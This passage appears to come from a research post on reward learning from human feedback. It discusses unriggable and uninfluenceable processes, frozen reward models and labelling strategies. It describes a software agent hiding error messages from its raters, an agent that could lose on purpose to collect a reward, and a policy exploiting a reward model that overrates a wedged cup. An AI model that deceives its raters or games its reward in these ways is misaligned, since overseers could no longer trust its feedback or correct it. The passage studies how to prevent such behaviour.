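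They call a process unriggable if the expected reward function is the same whatever the agent does. An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can arrange in advance to be rewarded for the other side's victory. Each side is still equally likely to be the one whose victory counts, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can now earn its reward by losing on purpose. They call a process uninfluenceable, which is a stronger condition, if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not change.

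People who label rollouts are in the same position as the parents. The software agent that hid error messages from its raters influenced their answers in this way, and it would keep doing so if they labelled a new batch. It is less clear that ordinary training encourages a policy to plan such influence. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* suggests that an agent could choose actions using its current estimate of the reward and update the estimate only afterwards, as Christiano and colleagues' system seems to do. The policy is then not rewarded for changing a later reward model. But misleading behaviour can still get favourable labels by accident, and the updated reward model will then reinforce it.

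Meta-Reward-Net, an extension of PEBBLE, uses the policy's performance when updating the reward model. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* calls for further study of whether this lets the policy bias its own reward.

Freezing the reward model removes the policy's incentive to influence the raters because the policy cannot affect a reward that already exists. Armstrong and colleagues compare telling an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago with telling it to maximise the reward that will be written there in an hour. Under the second instruction, the agent can write its own reward, which it cannot do under the first. But if the envelope already contains a mistake, an agent given the first instruction will maximise the mistake. Similarly, if a frozen reward model overrates a wedged cup, the policy still has a strong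 incentive to wedge the cup.

To remove the incentive while learning continues, they also propose using the reward that would have been learned if a fixed default policy had acted instead. For reward models, the nearest practical equivalent is to collect labels only on behaviour from other sources, such as demonstrations or the reference policy. The trained policy cannot influence those labels, but they may include no examples of behaviour it has just discovered. Labelling the policy's own rollouts covers that behaviour, but makes it possible for the policy to influence the labels again.

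Updating the reward model between runs is a compromise that keeps the reward fixed while the policy trains and lets developers test each new reward model before using it. If they keep a set of rollouts from other sources with verified outcomes, they can reject an update that scores known failures higher than before. Atari agents persistently exploited their reward models only when new feedback stopped, so pausing to collect new labels may be enough to correct the errors that raters can see.
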